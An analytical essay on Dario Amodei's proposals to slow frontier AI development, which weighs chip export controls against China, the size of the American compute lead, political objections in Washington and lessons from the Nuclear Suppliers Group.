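In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes a three-step plan that doesn't depend on China's consent. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

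A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation. It calls for required risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and slower frontier development generally. Under the speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to talk to China while keeping the export controls.

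The export controls would let American companies wait in this way without falling behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, or about 210 days. If American companies waited 90 days before each new generation and Chinese companies never waited, the lead would disappear during the third wait. The best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind in early December 2026, so by that measure a single wait could use up almost the whole lead. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too.

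Rhodium Group estimated how much stricter controls would widen the American lead in computing power, measured as the computing power installed in the United States relative to all that is available to Chinese companies at home or abroad. If Washington enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licenses for H200 chips, the lead in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it would be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending on how well China's own chip production went. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the lead would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and shrink to between threefold and fivefold by 2030.

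A larger lead buys less time than one might expect. Suppose American developers halted completely and China's computing power stayed the same, while the compute needed to match the last American model fell by a factor of r each year. If the lead is G-fold, China catches up after t years, when:

rᵗ = G

With r at 3, a sixfold lead lasts about 20 months and a twelvefold lead about 27. With r at 10, they last about nine months and 13 months. Doubling the lead adds only four to seven months, and growth in China's own computing power would reduce that gain. This may be enough for Amodei's short waits, but not for MIRI's decades.

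Stricter controls might also make it harder to bring China in. Amodei's first essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, China's commerce ministry promptly denounced it. In Beijing's view, the plan asks China to accept limits while the United States keeps its advantage. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, rules can't be limited to one alliance, and it proposes a process under the United Nations.

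The controls could help win China's agreement only if the United States were willing to relax some of them in return. Chips already delivered can't be recalled, so Amodei's position is stronger if China would cheat. It is weaker if both governments fear losing control of AI, because China would then have a reason to join even if it weren't behind.

### Objections in Washington

Members of both parties support withholding chips from China. In February 2026, after Trump had allowed limited sales, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said she and the Republican Jim Banks would introduce a bill to ban some of those sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Limits on American companies have much less support in the White House. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form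 of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had accepted guardrails in principle, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. A large company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a startup can, and Anthropic would also gain from controls that deprive its Chinese competitors of chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion but, unlike Sacks, favors regulation. Karpf thinks the public shouldn't leave the design of the rules to a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

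The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail. Anthropic's proposals would bind Anthropic too, and it has already given outside evaluators access. The company's interests are clearer on export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on its behalf, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI, which would give them a reason to slow other countries more than themselves.

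Chip companies have their own reasons to oppose using the chokepoints. Rhodium Group describes a camp around Nvidia's Jensen Huang that prefers to sell to China and keep it dependent on American technology. The think tank ITIF modeled a complete break with China and estimated that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year (Long 2025, *Decoupling Risks*). South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, European Union companies $15 billion, Taiwanese $14 billion and Japanese $12 billion, while companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion.

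About four-fifths of the lost sales would go to places that hold other chokepoints or belong to the same alliances. The model covers all kinds of chips, and few companies in those places could replace Nvidia's best products. But the model helps explain why allied governments hesitate to match American controls, since their companies gain most when only the United States withholds goods.

A limit on frontier training would cost the industry more than export controls do. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can offer other buyers some of the chips that China doesn't receive. If American developers had to train less, Nvidia's largest customers would need fewer chips, and no other market could easily replace them. The companies that accept controls on China would therefore probably fight much harder against limits at home.

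### What nuclear suppliers slowed and what got through

Both sides of the chip debate draw comparisons with nuclear weapons. Amodei said in January 2026 that selling H200 chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, sees the American chip controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime and proposes an agreement on secure chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that accepted safeguards would presumably receive chips, as members of the nuclear treaty may receive civilian reactors.

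Nuclear suppliers began to coordinate because a buyer had broken their trust. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. The next year seven suppliers met in London to agree on export rules. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, so Cold War rivals managed to restrain their own sales together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China, and decides by consensus.

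Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped or delayed some important transfers. Under American pressure, France gave up plans to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that could have separated plutonium for weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Export rules are only part of the reason, since many governments accepted American protection or decided that they didn't want a bomb.

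Pakistan got around the rules with know-how and small purchases. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home in 1975. Pakistan then bought parts from European companies, often items that no control list yet covered, and could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and had parts made in Malaysia. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some of those parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its program two months later. Iraq also bought much ordinary industrial equipment for its weapons program. Suppliers adopted a list of such dual-use goods only in 1992, after inspectors had discovered these purchases.

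The member states' own interests also weakened the rules. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from its main condition for nuclear trade. The United States urged the exemption because it wanted a closer partnership with India, and France and Russia supported it because they wanted to sell reactors.

Chip suppliers have an advantage that nuclear suppliers lacked. A country that has obtained 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA considers roughly enough for a bomb, no longer needs its suppliers. An AI developer needs more chips every year to stay at the frontier, so suppliers can still slow it by refusing to sell more, even after years of sales. This advantage largely disappears if the aim is to keep everyone's AI below a fixed level of ability.

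Chip suppliers would also have to give up far more business than nuclear suppliers did. Nuclear exports are a small trade between governments and a few specialized companies, and most countries never wanted an enrichment plant, but almost every large economy wants AI chips for ordinary commercial work.
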